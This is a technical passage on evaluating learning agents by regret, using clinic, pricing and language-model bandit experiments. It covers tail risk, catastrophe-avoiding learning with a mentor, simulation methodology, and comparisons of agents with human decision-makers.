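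The table compares a clinic that alternates between A and B for all 10,000 patients with the clinic that tests each on 250 patients and then commits to one.

| Score | Alternates throughout | Tests, then commits |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cures | 5,500 | 5,964 |
| Average cumulative regret | 500 | 36 |
| Simple regret | almost 0 | 0.0012 |
| Decisions more than 0.05 short of the best | 5,000 | 250 in 98.8% of runs, 9,750 in the rest |

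The committing clinic looks much better if only these 10,000 patients matter. But if other hospitals then use its final choice for a million patients, a simple regret of 0.0012 means they would lose about 1,200 cures on average, far more than the 464 the clinic gained by not alternating.

PAC guarantees don't measure the size of a mistake. An agent that gives all 10,000 patients a treatment 0.04 worse than the best makes no bad decisions if ε is 0.05, but its regret is 400. A PAC guarantee does limit the probability of a bad run, which average regret does not, but it doesn't limit how bad such a run can be.

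### Low regret and the final policy

Athey and colleagues faced the conflict between cumulative and simple regret when they designed an experiment on charitable giving. Each participant answered questions about themselves, saw one of eight charities, including Greenpeace and the National Rifle Association, and rated from −10 to 10 how people like them would feel about a $1,000 donation to it. The researchers wanted participants to see charities they liked, but also wanted to learn a good rule for matching charities to people after the experiment.

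The researchers first compared algorithms in simulations based on pilot data. One was Thompson sampling, which chooses each charity with the probability that it is the best one for that participant, given the results so far. In all four versions of the simulation, it had about a quarter less regret than random assignment, which shows every charity equally often. But the rule learned from its data was about half a percent worse than the rule learned from random assignment. The loss is small but notable, because Thompson sampling is designed to learn from its results. Two variants designed to learn a better final rule didn't beat random assignment either. The researchers suspect that such algorithms give up on some charities too quickly.

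Their own algorithm, TreeBagging, therefore keeps a minimum probability for every charity and lowers it so slowly that, by their formula, it is still about 8% after 1,500 participants. In the simulations, TreeBagging had about 20% less regret than random assignment and produced a final policy about 1% better. The researchers then used it in a real experiment, where the 1,560 participants in the learning phase gave an average rating of 3.4. The estimated average for random assignment was 1.9, but this estimate was too imprecise to determine the size of the benefit.

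Xu and colleagues explain why the conflict can be much worse when the task changes. An agent with sublinear regret has to stop exploring over time, so it collects little data on the actions it has rejected. This does limited harm if the final policy faces the same task, because both cumulative and simple regret can then reach their best rates in T. But people often change the goal, or the information a policy may use, after seeing the first results.

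One of their constructions can be described using the clinic. Suppose the clinic ignores age at first. Treatment A cures 70% of the young and 30% of the old, while B cures 40% of the young and either 50% or 10% of the old. A is better overall in both cases, so a low-regret agent gives B to few patients. If the clinic later decides to choose treatments by age, it needs to know which cure rate B has among the old, and it may have too little data to tell.

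Xu and colleagues prove that after such a change, an agent with cumulative regret of order √T can have simple regret of order T^(−1/4). Pure exploration would reduce this to T^(−1/2). For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants, simple regret would be 0.01 instead of 0.1. In their simulations, a standard low-regret algorithm never improved on the second task. Choosing at random 10% of the time fixed this but made cumulative regret grow linearly.

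The right amount of exploration depends on how many people the final policy will affect. For a million later patients, the formulas imply exploring throughout the first stage if it has 10,000 patients or fewer. If it has 100,000, about 10% of choices should be random. Extra exploration is worthwhile until the first stage exceeds 100 million patients. These figures ignore constants, so they indicate only rough scale.

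### Rare runs with very high regret

An average can hide a small chance of a very bad run. The clinic that tests and then commits has an average regret of 36, but its regret is 25 in 98.8% of runs and 975 in the rest. For this reason, Panda and Agrawal (2026) call expected regret "only a coarse summary" in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. They point out that in a clinical trial, a bad run could expose many patients to an inferior treatment.

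Agents that achieve the Lai–Robbins bound have this problem too. Some of them score each treatment by the highest cure rate that is still plausible given the results so far, and use the treatment with the highest score. Suppose none of the first k patients on A recover. At patient t, the highest plausible cure rate q for A is roughly the one that satisfies (1 − q)^k = 1/t. B's score stays a little above 0.5, so the agent doesn't return to A until about patient 2^k. The chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 9,500, and they keep the agent away from A for about 1,000 patients. An eleventh failure is 40% likely and doubles the wait. So a loss twice as large is about 0.4 times as likely.

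The probability of a large regret falls even more slowly for many rewards on a continuous scale, such as those that follow a bell curve. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that the chance of a regret above x is roughly 1/x in these cases, so a regret twice as large is about half as likely. The most likely cause is again that the best action does badly in its first few trials and the agent then rarely uses it. They also show that average regret can grow almost linearly if the rewards of the best action vary more than the designer assumed.

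More exploration makes bad runs rarer but raises average regret. According to Fan and Glynn, doubling the exploration makes the probability of a loss larger than x fall as 1/x² or faster, instead of 1/x, so a loss twice as large is at most about a quarter as likely. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) studies an algorithm with a fixed schedule of forced exploration and finds that the higher average regret is unavoidable, because no other agent that uses the inferior action equally often on average can make bad runs rarer than this algorithm does. Choosing the agent with the lowest average regret can therefore mean accepting a higher risk of a very large loss.

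Evaluators can partly answer this objection by reporting the worst runs and the spread of results along with the average, but they need enough runs for a bad one to be likely to appear. The chance of seeing at least one bad run of the committing clinic is only 11% in ten runs, but 70% in a hundred. The average regret over ten runs is 25 if they all go well and 120 if one goes badly.

### Who bears the losses

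A regret total doesn't show who bore the losses. In a typical run of the committing clinic, all 25 lost cures are among the first 500 patients, and the later patients benefit. Losses can also fall mainly on one group. In the charitable-giving experiment, average ratings mostly rose over time among conservatives, but among liberals they ended lower than they began. The estimates were noisy, but the overall average would have hidden any such difference.

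Because regret is a sum, an evaluator can split it exactly by group or by period. Suppose a regret of 100 lost cures consists of 10 among 9,000 young patients and 90 among 1,000 old ones. That is about 1 lost cure per thousand young patients and 90 per thousand old ones. The split shows that the burden is unequal, but someone still has to judge whether it is acceptable. An ordinary trial also places a burden on its participants, often a larger one. Athey and colleagues note that adaptive experiments ease the ethical concern about giving people clearly inferior treatments.

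### Irreversible harm

A more serious objection is that an agent can have sublinear regret and still be almost certain to cause a disaster. Suppose an agent's chance of causing an irreparable disaster is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, while the comparator never causes one. If the reward is the chance of avoiding disaster in each round, the agent's regret after 1,000 rounds is only about 6.5, and it grows logarithmically. But the agent's chance of avoiding disaster in all 1,000 rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 1000/1001, which is 1 in 1,001.

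In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that the usual goal of sublinear regret assumes that irreparable disasters can't happen. Most learning algorithms try every action and rely on later successes to make up for early mistakes. The researchers instead multiply the chances of avoiding disaster in each round and compare the agent's product with that of a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI system. They require the total difference, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. The agent can ask the mentor what to do, but the share of rounds in which it needs to ask should shrink.

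They prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a disaster, even if the mentor never would. It becomes possible under two main assumptions: the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if disasters were impossible, and an action the mentor takes in one case is nearly as safe in similar cases. Their agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks for help when a case is too different from those in which it has seen the mentor take the action the algorithm proposes.

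Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to multi-step problems in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their example, one action leads permanently to "Heaven", where rewards are high, and another leads permanently to "Hell", where they are low. An agent with no other information can only guess. Like standard regret in the shop example, some definitions of regret count an agent in Hell as successful, because they compare actions only in the situations it reaches. The researchers instead let the mentor and the agent start from the same place and follow their own paths. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is T − 1.

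Their agent achieves sublinear regret while asking a sublinear number of questions, but it may still ask many. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million rounds is about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and about 530,000 if ten numbers do. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and the researchers say it is not ready for practical use. Since they measure regret against the mentor, low regret is reassuring only if the mentor is safe.

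*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. If some cases are extremely unfamiliar, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms take this kind of risk when they begin by trying every action. An agent that acts only in fairly familiar cases can achieve sublinear regret. But if every case is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, because acting even once risks an enormous loss and never acting may waste every opportunity.

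Another approach is to require the agent to do nearly as well as an established safe policy. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that this can allow linear regret against the best policy. With bandit feedback, an agent guaranteed never to fall more than a fixed total behind one safe action must, in the worst case, have linear regret against other actions. A clinic with such a guarantee can test a new treatment on only a limited number of patients, so it may never discover that the treatment is better.

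## Measuring regret where the true payoffs are known

To calculate regret exactly, an evaluator has to know the payoff every action would have given. The evaluator sets the payoffs in a simulator, and the experimenter sets them in a laboratory task. A labelled dataset also works because it lists the right answer for every case. Researchers use all three to compare learning agents before those agents treat patients or set prices.

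### Setting up the test

Evaluators should fix the number of rounds, T, before they run anything, because the ranking can depend on it. The earlier pair of agents had regrets of 0.002 × T and 2√T, so someone who chose T afterwards could make either one win. Some agents also plan around T. A clinic that tests treatments on the first 5% of its patients and then commits to one would test more people if it expected more patients, so stopping the count early misrepresents its performance.

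Each agent then needs many runs with different *seeds*. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed produces the same draws. The more regret varies between runs, the more runs are needed. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. For the clinic that tests and then commits, whose regret is usually 25 but occasionally 975, the standard deviation is about 103. The standard error is therefore 33 with ten runs, almost as large as the average regret of 36 that the evaluator is trying to measure, and about 3 with a thousand runs.

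Every agent should also treat the same simulated patients. Before any agent starts, the evaluator can draw a table of how each patient would respond to each treatment, and then look up the result of each choice. This technique is called *common random numbers*. Suppose A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%, and an agent gives B to 100 of 1,000 patients. On average, it cures 10 fewer than a clinic that always uses A. If the two treat separate groups of patients, the difference in cures has a standard deviation of about 22, and it takes about 480 runs to reduce the standard error of the average difference to 1. If they treat the same patients, the 900 who get A either way add nothing to the difference. The standard deviation falls to 7 (assuming that a patient's responses to the two treatments are independent), and 49 runs are enough.

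Pseudo-regret removes this noise, since it is exactly 10 in every such run. But it requires the true average payoff of every action, which can be hard to calculate in multi-step tasks. Common draws still help with pseudo-regret, because early luck affects which treatment an agent settles on.

A regret of 40 means little until the reader knows what simple methods achieve on the same task. These are the usual reference algorithms:

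- Random choice uses every action equally often, so its regret is what an agent gets without learning anything.
- Greedy always uses the action with the best average so far. This is the rule that locked the clinic onto B.
- ε-greedy does the same in most rounds but chooses at random in a small share of them, such as 5%.
- UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", adds a bonus to each action's average and uses the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions it has tried less often.
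- Thompson sampling, which the charitable-giving researchers also tested, draws one plausible cure rate for each treatment and uses the treatment with the highest draw.

Suppose treatment A has cured 48 of 80 patients and treatment B has cured 10 of 20. The greedy algorithm chooses A. A common version of UCB adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to each treatment's observed cure rate, where t is the number of patients so far and n is the number who took that treatment. The bonus is 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, which brings the totals to 0.94 and 1.18, so UCB chooses B. Thompson sampling chooses B about one time in five, because B's cure rate is still uncertain after only 20 patients.

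Reference algorithms can also show whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, tested whether language models benefit from watching each other on a task with 25 actions and 100 rounds. They also ran UCB on the same eight seeds, both alone and in a version that could copy its peers. The copying version earned about 26 more in total, so watching peers could help on this task. Three small open models that could watch their peers showed no clear advantage over the same models working alone at the same cost.

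The same experiment shows why evaluators need a rule for missing answers. Agents could produce only a limited amount of text in each round. Those based on the model Qwen3-14B completed a choice in 98% of rounds when working alone but in only 81% when they could watch others, because they sometimes reached the text limit while deciding whom to watch. A round without a valid choice earned zero, so the results reflected these failures, which a different scoring rule would have hidden.

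Regret measured in cures can't be compared with regret measured in dollars, so evaluators often *normalize* regret by dividing it by a standard amount. The committing clinic's regret of 36 is 3.6% of the 1,000 it would incur by giving all 10,000 patients B, and 7.2% of the regret from choosing at random. Either divisor is reasonable if evaluators state which one they used. Normalized regrets are on the same scale, but the tasks may still differ in difficulty.

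The final report should include both the standard error and the spread across runs. Adding runs shrinks the standard error but not the spread, which shows how far a single clinic's result could be from the average.

### Turning a labelled dataset into a test

Labelled datasets provide more realistic contexts than simulators, whose patients behave exactly as the designer decided. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 photographs of skin conditions, each with a correct diagnosis from a list of five. An ordinary learning program sees the correct diagnosis after every photograph. To turn the dataset into a contextual bandit, the evaluator treats the five diagnoses as actions, shows the agent one photograph at a time, and tells it only whether its choice was right. If the agent is wrong, it doesn't find out which of the other four was correct. The evaluator knows the correct diagnosis for every photograph,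 so it can calculate the agent's regret without estimating any payoffs.

Bietti and colleagues did this with more than 500 datasets, including medical, text and gene-expression data, in shuffled order. They scored each agent by its average cost over the whole run, with a cost of 1 for each wrong answer in most datasets. Every agent on a dataset has the same comparator, so a difference in average cost is also a difference in regret per round. For some comparisons they normalized the score using a program that sees every correct answer:

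normalized loss = (agent's average cost − informed program's average cost) / informed program's average cost.

If the informed program is wrong 20% of the time and the agent 25% of the time, the normalized loss is 0.25. This measure separates the effect of bandit feedback from the difficulty of the photographs.

The researchers found that relative performance varied so much between datasets that an overall average was not very informative, so they counted statistically significant wins and losses instead. On 330 datasets they had not used to choose the algorithms' settings, RegCB, a relative of UCB that uses contexts, performed best overall. Greedy was a close second, with seven more losses than wins against RegCB and 54 more wins than losses against ε-greedy.

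This is surprising for a rule that never explores on purpose. The likely explanation is that varied contexts lead it to try different actions anyway. If A looks better for young patients and B looks better for old ones, a greedy clinic keeps using both treatments and learning about both. The clinic that locked onto B had no such variety.

Greedy's success also depended on the settings. The result above comes from scoring a right answer as −1 and a wrong one as 0. When the researchers scored them as 0 and 1 instead, greedy had 64 more losses than wins against RegCB. The two scales express the same preferences, but an algorithm whose estimates start at zero begins by expecting wrong answers on the first scale and right answers on the second. When the researchers chose the best settings separately for each dataset, Cover-NU, which explores deliberately, had 93 more wins than losses against greedy,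 though it also had more settings to choose from.

A greedy agent therefore belongs in any comparison. If another agent can't beat it on a task, the comparison gives no evidence that the other agent's exploration is useful there. In these datasets, cases arrive in random order, the right answers don't change, and no action affects the next case, so the results don't show that exploration is unnecessary elsewhere. A greedy agent can fail badly on problems that require deliberate exploration, and its records are a poor basis for evaluating other policies later.

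### How averaging can reverse a ranking

An evaluator with a simulator also has to choose which environments to simulate. *Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. It simulates an online florist with 15 bouquets to sell in a season of 20 periods. In each period, the florist chooses its bid for a search advertisement and the discount on a bouquet bought with a vase. The florist doesn't know how clicks respond to its bid or how much customers will pay, and it learns about both over 500 seasons.

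The main agent uses a form of Thompson sampling. It considers 125 possible markets, draws a plausible one every period, and follows the best plan for that market. An alternative method, *certainty equivalence*, acts each season as if its current estimates were correct. Like greedy, it never experiments on purpose. Another version of the main agent draws a market only once per season. The table gives each method's average regret in dollars over 500 seasons, based on 2,000 simulated runs per method.

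| Method | In one strong market | Averaged over the 125 markets |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 11.4 | 74.0 |
| Agent, one draw per period | 25.4 | 33.6 |
| Agent, one draw per season | 37.4 | 109.4 |

In the strong market, certainty equivalence beats the main agent by 14.0 (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 15.9). Averaged over all the markets, the main agent beats certainty equivalence by 40.4 (29.7 to 51.1). Both estimates are precise, so more runs would not settle which method is better.

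Certainty equivalence does well in the strong market because its own plans include bidding, which produces the data it needs without extra spending on experiments. In other markets its plans may produce less useful data. In an extreme case, Mohammadi gave the methods a starting belief that advertisements had only a 2% probability of attracting enough extra clicks, when in fact they did. Certainty equivalence never placed a bid, so it never saw evidence against this belief, and it lost more than half of the achievable revenue in every season. The main agent first placed a bid after about three seasons on average, and the version with one draw per season did so after about fifty.

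The average is a Bayesian regret, so it depends on how likely each market is. The study gave all 125 markets the same probability. If a florist were at least 75% sure of being in the strong market and thought the other markets equally likely, certainty equivalence would have the lower average regret, provided that the methods still started from equal probabilities. The choice of method matters far more in the extreme case than in the strong market, where the two methods differ by only $14 over 500 seasons and a fully informed seller would earn about $804 per season.

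Averaging over markets also changes which information reduces regret most. Mohammadi gave the once-per-season version part of the truth and let it learn the rest. In the strong market, giving it the true click response reduced its regret from 37.4 to 6.5, while giving it the true amounts customers would pay reduced it only to 31.0. On average across all markets, the amounts customers would pay helped more.

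An evaluator can avoid misleading readers by reporting the regret in each type of environment as well as the average. Even then, a simulation can overstate how well an agent would do in practice. The florist's true market was always one of the 125 that the agent considered, which might not be true for a real shop.

### Language models as agents

An evaluator can also run these tests on a language model. The evaluator describes the actions in words, supplies the results so far and asks the model to choose an action, but this procedure does not make the model explore.

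In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly passed arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time, the same success rates as in the clinic. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B tended to choose one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB tried both agents and then mostly chose the better one.

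These early commitments added little regret. Even a run that always chose the worse agent would have a pseudo-regret of only 5, compared with 2.5 for choosing at random. Fifty rounds are also too few to tell the two agents apart reliably. After 25 questions each, the worse agent would have the better record about one time in five.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes a longer test of 500 rounds with Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The share of rounds in which each algorithm chose the best action implies that the other actions had an expected payoff 0.2 lower, so the largest possible regret over 500 rounds was 100.

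| Agent | Number of runs | Average regret | Runs that abandoned the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1,000 | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 25.7 | 0% |
| ε-greedy | 1,000 | 45.0 | 23% |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 48.5 | 47% |
| Llama at temperature 0 | 20 | 90.0 | 90% |
| Llama at temperature 1.5 | 20 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Llama with DORA | 20 | 28.7 | 0% |

The last column counts runs in which the agent never used the best action in the second half. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature zero, the model did much worse than greedy. With only 20 runs, the true share of runs that abandon the best action could be from about 68% to 99%, but even 68% would leave the model's regret well above greedy's. Raising the temperature helped, though it also produced more invalid answers. DORA prompts the model for several possible actions and chooses among them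 at random, with less randomness as the run goes on. It did almost as well as Thompson sampling without retraining the model.

Unlike UCB, a language model can be influenced by the names of the actions. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three actions with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one version, the names were meaningless strings. In others, the names suggested which action was best, either correctly or with the best and worst names swapped. The paper divided regret by the regret of always choosing the worst action, so random choice would score 0.5. Each condition was run ten times.

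With meaningless names, Qwen3-32B scored about 0.15, the same as UCB. When the names "Highest" and "Lowest" were on the right actions, it scored between 0 and 0.03. When those names were swapped, it scored between 0.71 and 0.90, which is worse than choosing blindly. OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model, reached 1.00 in one task by choosing the worst action in every round. The rewards in this comparison did not vary randomly, so trying each action once would have revealed the best one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much harder to mislead, but its score still rose to 0.56 in a clothing task where the names conflicted with its prior knowledge of clothes. Evaluators who want to measure learning from results should therefore include a version with meaningless names.

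Models can also recognize a task and recall its answer. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) scored models, including Opus 5, on how close they came to the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function. For some standard test functions, the models could write down the exact answer without searching, which gave a regret of zero. The study therefore added disguised versions with relabelled inputs and rescaled outputs, and divided the regret by the scaling factor to keep the scores comparable.

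*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in a more realistic setting. Eleven models each ran a simulated business, designing and pricing products for 24 customers while competing with three automated rivals. Most models played ten times with different seeds. The evaluators knew what every customer would pay, so they could calculate the most profitable offer in each round and split each model's regret into two parts: profit lost on customers it should have won but didn't, and profit lost by charging too little.

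Reasoning changed the kind of mistake GPT-5.4 made. Without reasoning, it lost $7,703 of possible profit by missing customers and $3,054 by winning customers at prices that were too low. With a high reasoning setting, the loss from missed customers fell to $1,570, while the loss from low prices rose to $5,058. Total regret fell by more than a third.

The most profitable model, Opus 4.6, earned $2,976, or 32% of the best possible profit. That percentage makes the models look worse than they are, because no learner could earn the best possible profit, which requires knowing every customer's preferences and every rival's current offer. Thompson sampling with a separate record for each customer is a more useful reference. It earned $1,426 and beat six of the eleven models at their basic settings, even though it learned only from wins and losses while the models also had access to each winning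 offer.

The rivals in this market also cut their prices in response to a stronger agent, which reduced the best profit available to it. Policy regret addresses this problem. Ahmed and colleagues recalculated the scores against a fixed set of rival offers and found almost the same ranking. They also changed the preferences of half the customers partway through, without telling the models. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had improved fastest before the change, but their success rates with the affected customers ended about 19 percentage points below their earlier peak.

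Some of the newest models have taken tests that score only the final choice. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. The best variant had a value of 8.76, and every search began from one with a value of 6.87. The models' final picks fell short of the best by 1.00 to 1.14 on average. A simple rule that tried small changes to its best variant and sometimes repeated a measurement fell short by 0.89.

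Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made opposite mistakes. Opus 4.7 spent 75% of its measurements on variants it had already tested, so it missed better ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14% on repeats and often picked a variant that had looked good in a single lucky measurement. GPT-6.1 Sol spent 44% on repeats, which was closer to the simple rules' 24% to 38%. On real data for one protein, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a better variant than the simple rule on average, but the difference was uncertain. The comparison somewhat favored the simple rule, because the researchers chose its number of repeats after seeing which worked best. They also gave the models no tools, so a model that could write and run its own search program might do better.

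*CrashGym* (2026) measured how much experiments help models make decisions in simulated market crashes. It covered GPT-5.5 and three deployments called Sol, Terra and Luna, with 48 decisions per condition. Sol's average regret per decision was 6.1 when it could only observe the market and 0.8 when it could first choose experiments to run. Terra's fell from 19.9 to 3.6 and GPT-5.5's from 10.0 to 1.6. Luna's fell from 7.7 to 4.6, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement. A fixed set of experiments worked about as well as the models' own choices, so the gains came from the extra information and not clearly from skill in choosing experiments. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose how to calculate the uncertainty after seeing the results.

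### People and machines on the same task

Laboratory tasks let researchers calculate a person's regret the same way as a machine's. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took human data from two earlier experiments and ran language models, UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy on the same tasks.

| | Two actions | Four actions |
|---|---|---|
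| People | 45, recruited online | 31, in a laboratory |
| Length | 20 games of 10 rounds each | 300 rounds |
| Average rewards | Fixed during each game | Drifting in every round |
| Runs of each language model | 300 games | 15 |
| How regret was calculated | From the true averages | From the rewards drawn in each round |
| Result | Little difference | People had the lowest regret |

The two-action task was too easy to separate the participants. The two actions' average rewards typically differed by about 11 points, and the noise in a single reward had a standard deviation of about 3, so trying each action once would identify the better one about nine times in ten. People, models and algorithms all had low regret, and the differences between them were about the size of one wrong choice. Thompson sampling and ε-greedy did slightly worse than people and language models, but these algorithms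 are designed for long runs and had only ten rounds to benefit from what they learned.

The four-action task required participants to keep checking whether another action had become better. People explored at a fairly steady rate throughout. The language models and UCB relied increasingly on the action that looked best until about round 50, and then had to adjust as the rewards changed. Models that reasoned before answering had much lower regret than those that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the human level and did better than the standard algorithms.

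The standard algorithms were weak baselines here. Their guarantees assume stable payoffs, and ordinary UCB gives a reward from round 5 as much weight as one from round 295. A version that gradually discounts old results would be a fairer comparison. People beat the standard algorithms, but may not have been close to the best achievable performance.

The regret figures from the two tasks can't be compared either. In the two-action task, someone who always chose the better action would have zero regret. In the four-action task, Zhang and colleagues compared each choice with the action that happened to pay most in that round. As in the earlier five-patient example, the comparison then includes luck, which raises everyone's regret and makes the differences between participants look proportionally smaller.

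The conditions differed slightly for people and models. People saw colored buttons on a screen, while the models received a written list of every earlier choice and reward. The models therefore didn't have to remember anything, yet people still did better on the harder task. People could also earn a bonus for good performance on that task.

The language models were GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Reasoning already brought some of them close to the human level, so humans may no longer have an advantage over current models on this task.

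## Using a person's decisions as the standard of comparison

Zhang and colleagues could calculate regret for people and machines in laboratory tasks. A real clinic can't calculate it for a doctor or an agent because the best treatment is unknown, but the difference between their regrets doesn't depend on which treatment is best.

Write a_t for the agent's action in round t and h_t for the person's. The *excess regret over the human* is the agent's regret minus the person's on the same cases:

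E(T) = Σ [max_a μ(a|x_t) − μ(a_t|x_t)] − Σ [max_a μ(a|x_t) − μ(h_t|x_t)].

The average reward of the best action appears in both sums, so it cancels:

E(T) = Σ [μ(h_t|x_t) − μ(a_t|x_t)].

Suppose that, for the same 1,000 patients, a doctor's choices would cure 600 on average and the agent's would cure 640. The excess regret is −40, which is negative because the agent did better. It doesn't depend on how many patients the best policy would cure. If that number is 700, the regrets are 100 for the doctor and 60 for the agent, and if it is 900, they are 300 and 260.

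Subtracting one regret from the other cancels the optimum only if both are measured against the same optimum, so the person and the agent have to decide the same cases. In the earlier example, two clinics had 10,000 patients each, and one clinic's patients were sicker. A doctor who always gave the sicker patients the better treatment would cure 2,000, while an agent choosing at random in the other clinic would cure 5,500. Comparing total cures would make the agent look better by 3,500, although its regret is 500 and the doctor's is zero. In multi-step problems, the comparison again has to cover whole courses of treatment.

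Because the optimum cancels out, excess regret also doesn't show how far the agent or the doctor is from it. The agent that beats the doctor by 40 cures may still fall 60 or 260 cures short of the optimum. An excess regret of zero could mean that both are choosing perfectly or that both are losing the same number of cures through mistakes.

### Four comparisons with people

A claim that an agent "beat the human" can refer to at least four different comparisons. Suppose a doctor would have given the earlier five patients A, B, B, A and A, where the average cure rate is 60% for A and 50% for B.

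| Round | Reward on A | Reward on B | Agent's choice | Doctor's choice | Agent's reward | Doctor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B | A | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | A | B | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | A | A | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | A | A | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | | | 2 | 4 |

The agent's score depends on what stands in for the human:

| Standard | Formula | Agent's score |
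|---|---|---|
| The doctor's expected reward | Σ [μ(h_t) − μ(a_t)] | 0 |
| The reward the doctor happened to get | Σ [r_t(h_t) − r_t(a_t)] | 2 |
| A rule said to represent doctors, here "always A" | Σ [μ(A) − μ(a_t)] | 0.2 |
| The doctor's action, treated as correct | Number of rounds in which a_t differs from h_t | 2 |

The doctor and the agent each used B twice, so both have a pseudo-regret of 0.2 and the excess is zero. The doctor still collects twice as many cures, by luck. Over a longer run, if the two choose differently for 200 of 1,000 patients, luck gives the difference in cures a standard deviation of about 10 even when their choices are equally good on average (assuming a patient's responses to the two treatments are independent). A lead of 10 cures is therefore weak evidence that either is better. In a real archive, the evaluator also has to estimate the agent's rewards wherever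 the doctor chose differently.

A rule can perform better or worse than the people it represents. In this example, "always A" is better than the doctor, so an agent that matches the doctor does worse than the rule. If the rule had been "always B", the same agent would have beaten it by 0.3 without being any better than the doctor.

### Counting disagreement as error

Treating the person's action as correct lets us score an agent without knowing outcomes, but it counts the agent as wrong when the agent is right and the person is wrong. Suppose there are 100 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option. The person is right in 70, the agent in 80, and both in 60. The agent alone is then right in 20 cases, the person alone in 10, and neither in the last 10. With only two options, they agree whenever both are wrong, so they disagree only in the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right.

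An evaluator who counts each disagreement with the person as an error attributes 30 errors to the agent, but in 20 of those cases the agent's decision was better than the person's. The evaluator also misses the 10 errors that the agent and the person both made.

An agent that copied the person would score 100% but be right in only 70 cases, while an agent that was right every time would score 70%, the same as the agent in the example. An agent that agrees with this person 70% of the time could be right in anywhere from 40 to 100 cases.

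Agreement is more informative if the person is nearly always right. If the person is right in 99 of 100 decisions and the agent agrees with 95 of them, the agent is right in 94 to 96. But the evaluator needs other evidence that the person is that reliable.

Even a correct count of right and wrong decisions ignores how much each one matters. If the agent gains 1 from each of the 20 improvements and loses 3 in each of the 10 cases where only the person was right, it ends up 10 behind the person. Excess regret includes these amounts.

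Agreement is an especially poor score for an agent designed to improve on the decisions it learns from. *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (Huang, Downs and Rahmani, 2024) derives new dosing policies from records of earlier ones. The new policies did better than the baselines even when the policy they learned from was not the best available. Scoring them by agreement with that earlier policy would have penalized the improvement.

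### When a learning agent catches up

An agent that learns while making decisions often starts out worse than an experienced person. Suppose the person loses 0.03 per decision compared with the best action, and the agent's regret after t decisions is 2√t.

| Decisions | Agent's regret | Person's regret | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 1,111 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 60 | 29 |
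| 4,444 | 133 | 133 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 300 | −100 |

After t decisions, the agent loses about 1/√t on its next one. This falls to 0.03, the person's average loss per decision, after about 1,111 decisions. From then on the agent decides better than the person, but it has already lost about 33 more in total. Their total losses are equal when the agent's 2√t equals the person's 0.03t, after about 4,444 decisions.

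If a trial stopped after 2,000 decisions, the agent's cumulative regret would still be higher than the person's, although the agent had been making the better decisions for almost 900 cases. The total excess regret is the right figure for judging whether the trial was good for its patients. Someone deciding who should treat the next patient needs the slope of the excess-regret curve, which is already negative at that point.

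In general, if the agent's regret is c√t and the person loses h per decision, the agent starts making better decisions than the person after (c/2h)² decisions. Its total regret falls below the person's after (c/h)² decisions, which is four times as long. Both times increase steeply as h gets smaller. With c = 2 and h = 0.015, the agent needs 4,444 decisions to become the better decision-maker and 17,778 to have the lower total regret.

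This calculation assumes that the person doesn't improve and that the agent's loss per decision keeps shrinking towards zero. An agent restricted to simple policies may never catch up. If the best policy it can learn loses 0.04 per decision, a person who loses 0.03 stays ahead however long the agent runs.

### The warfarin study

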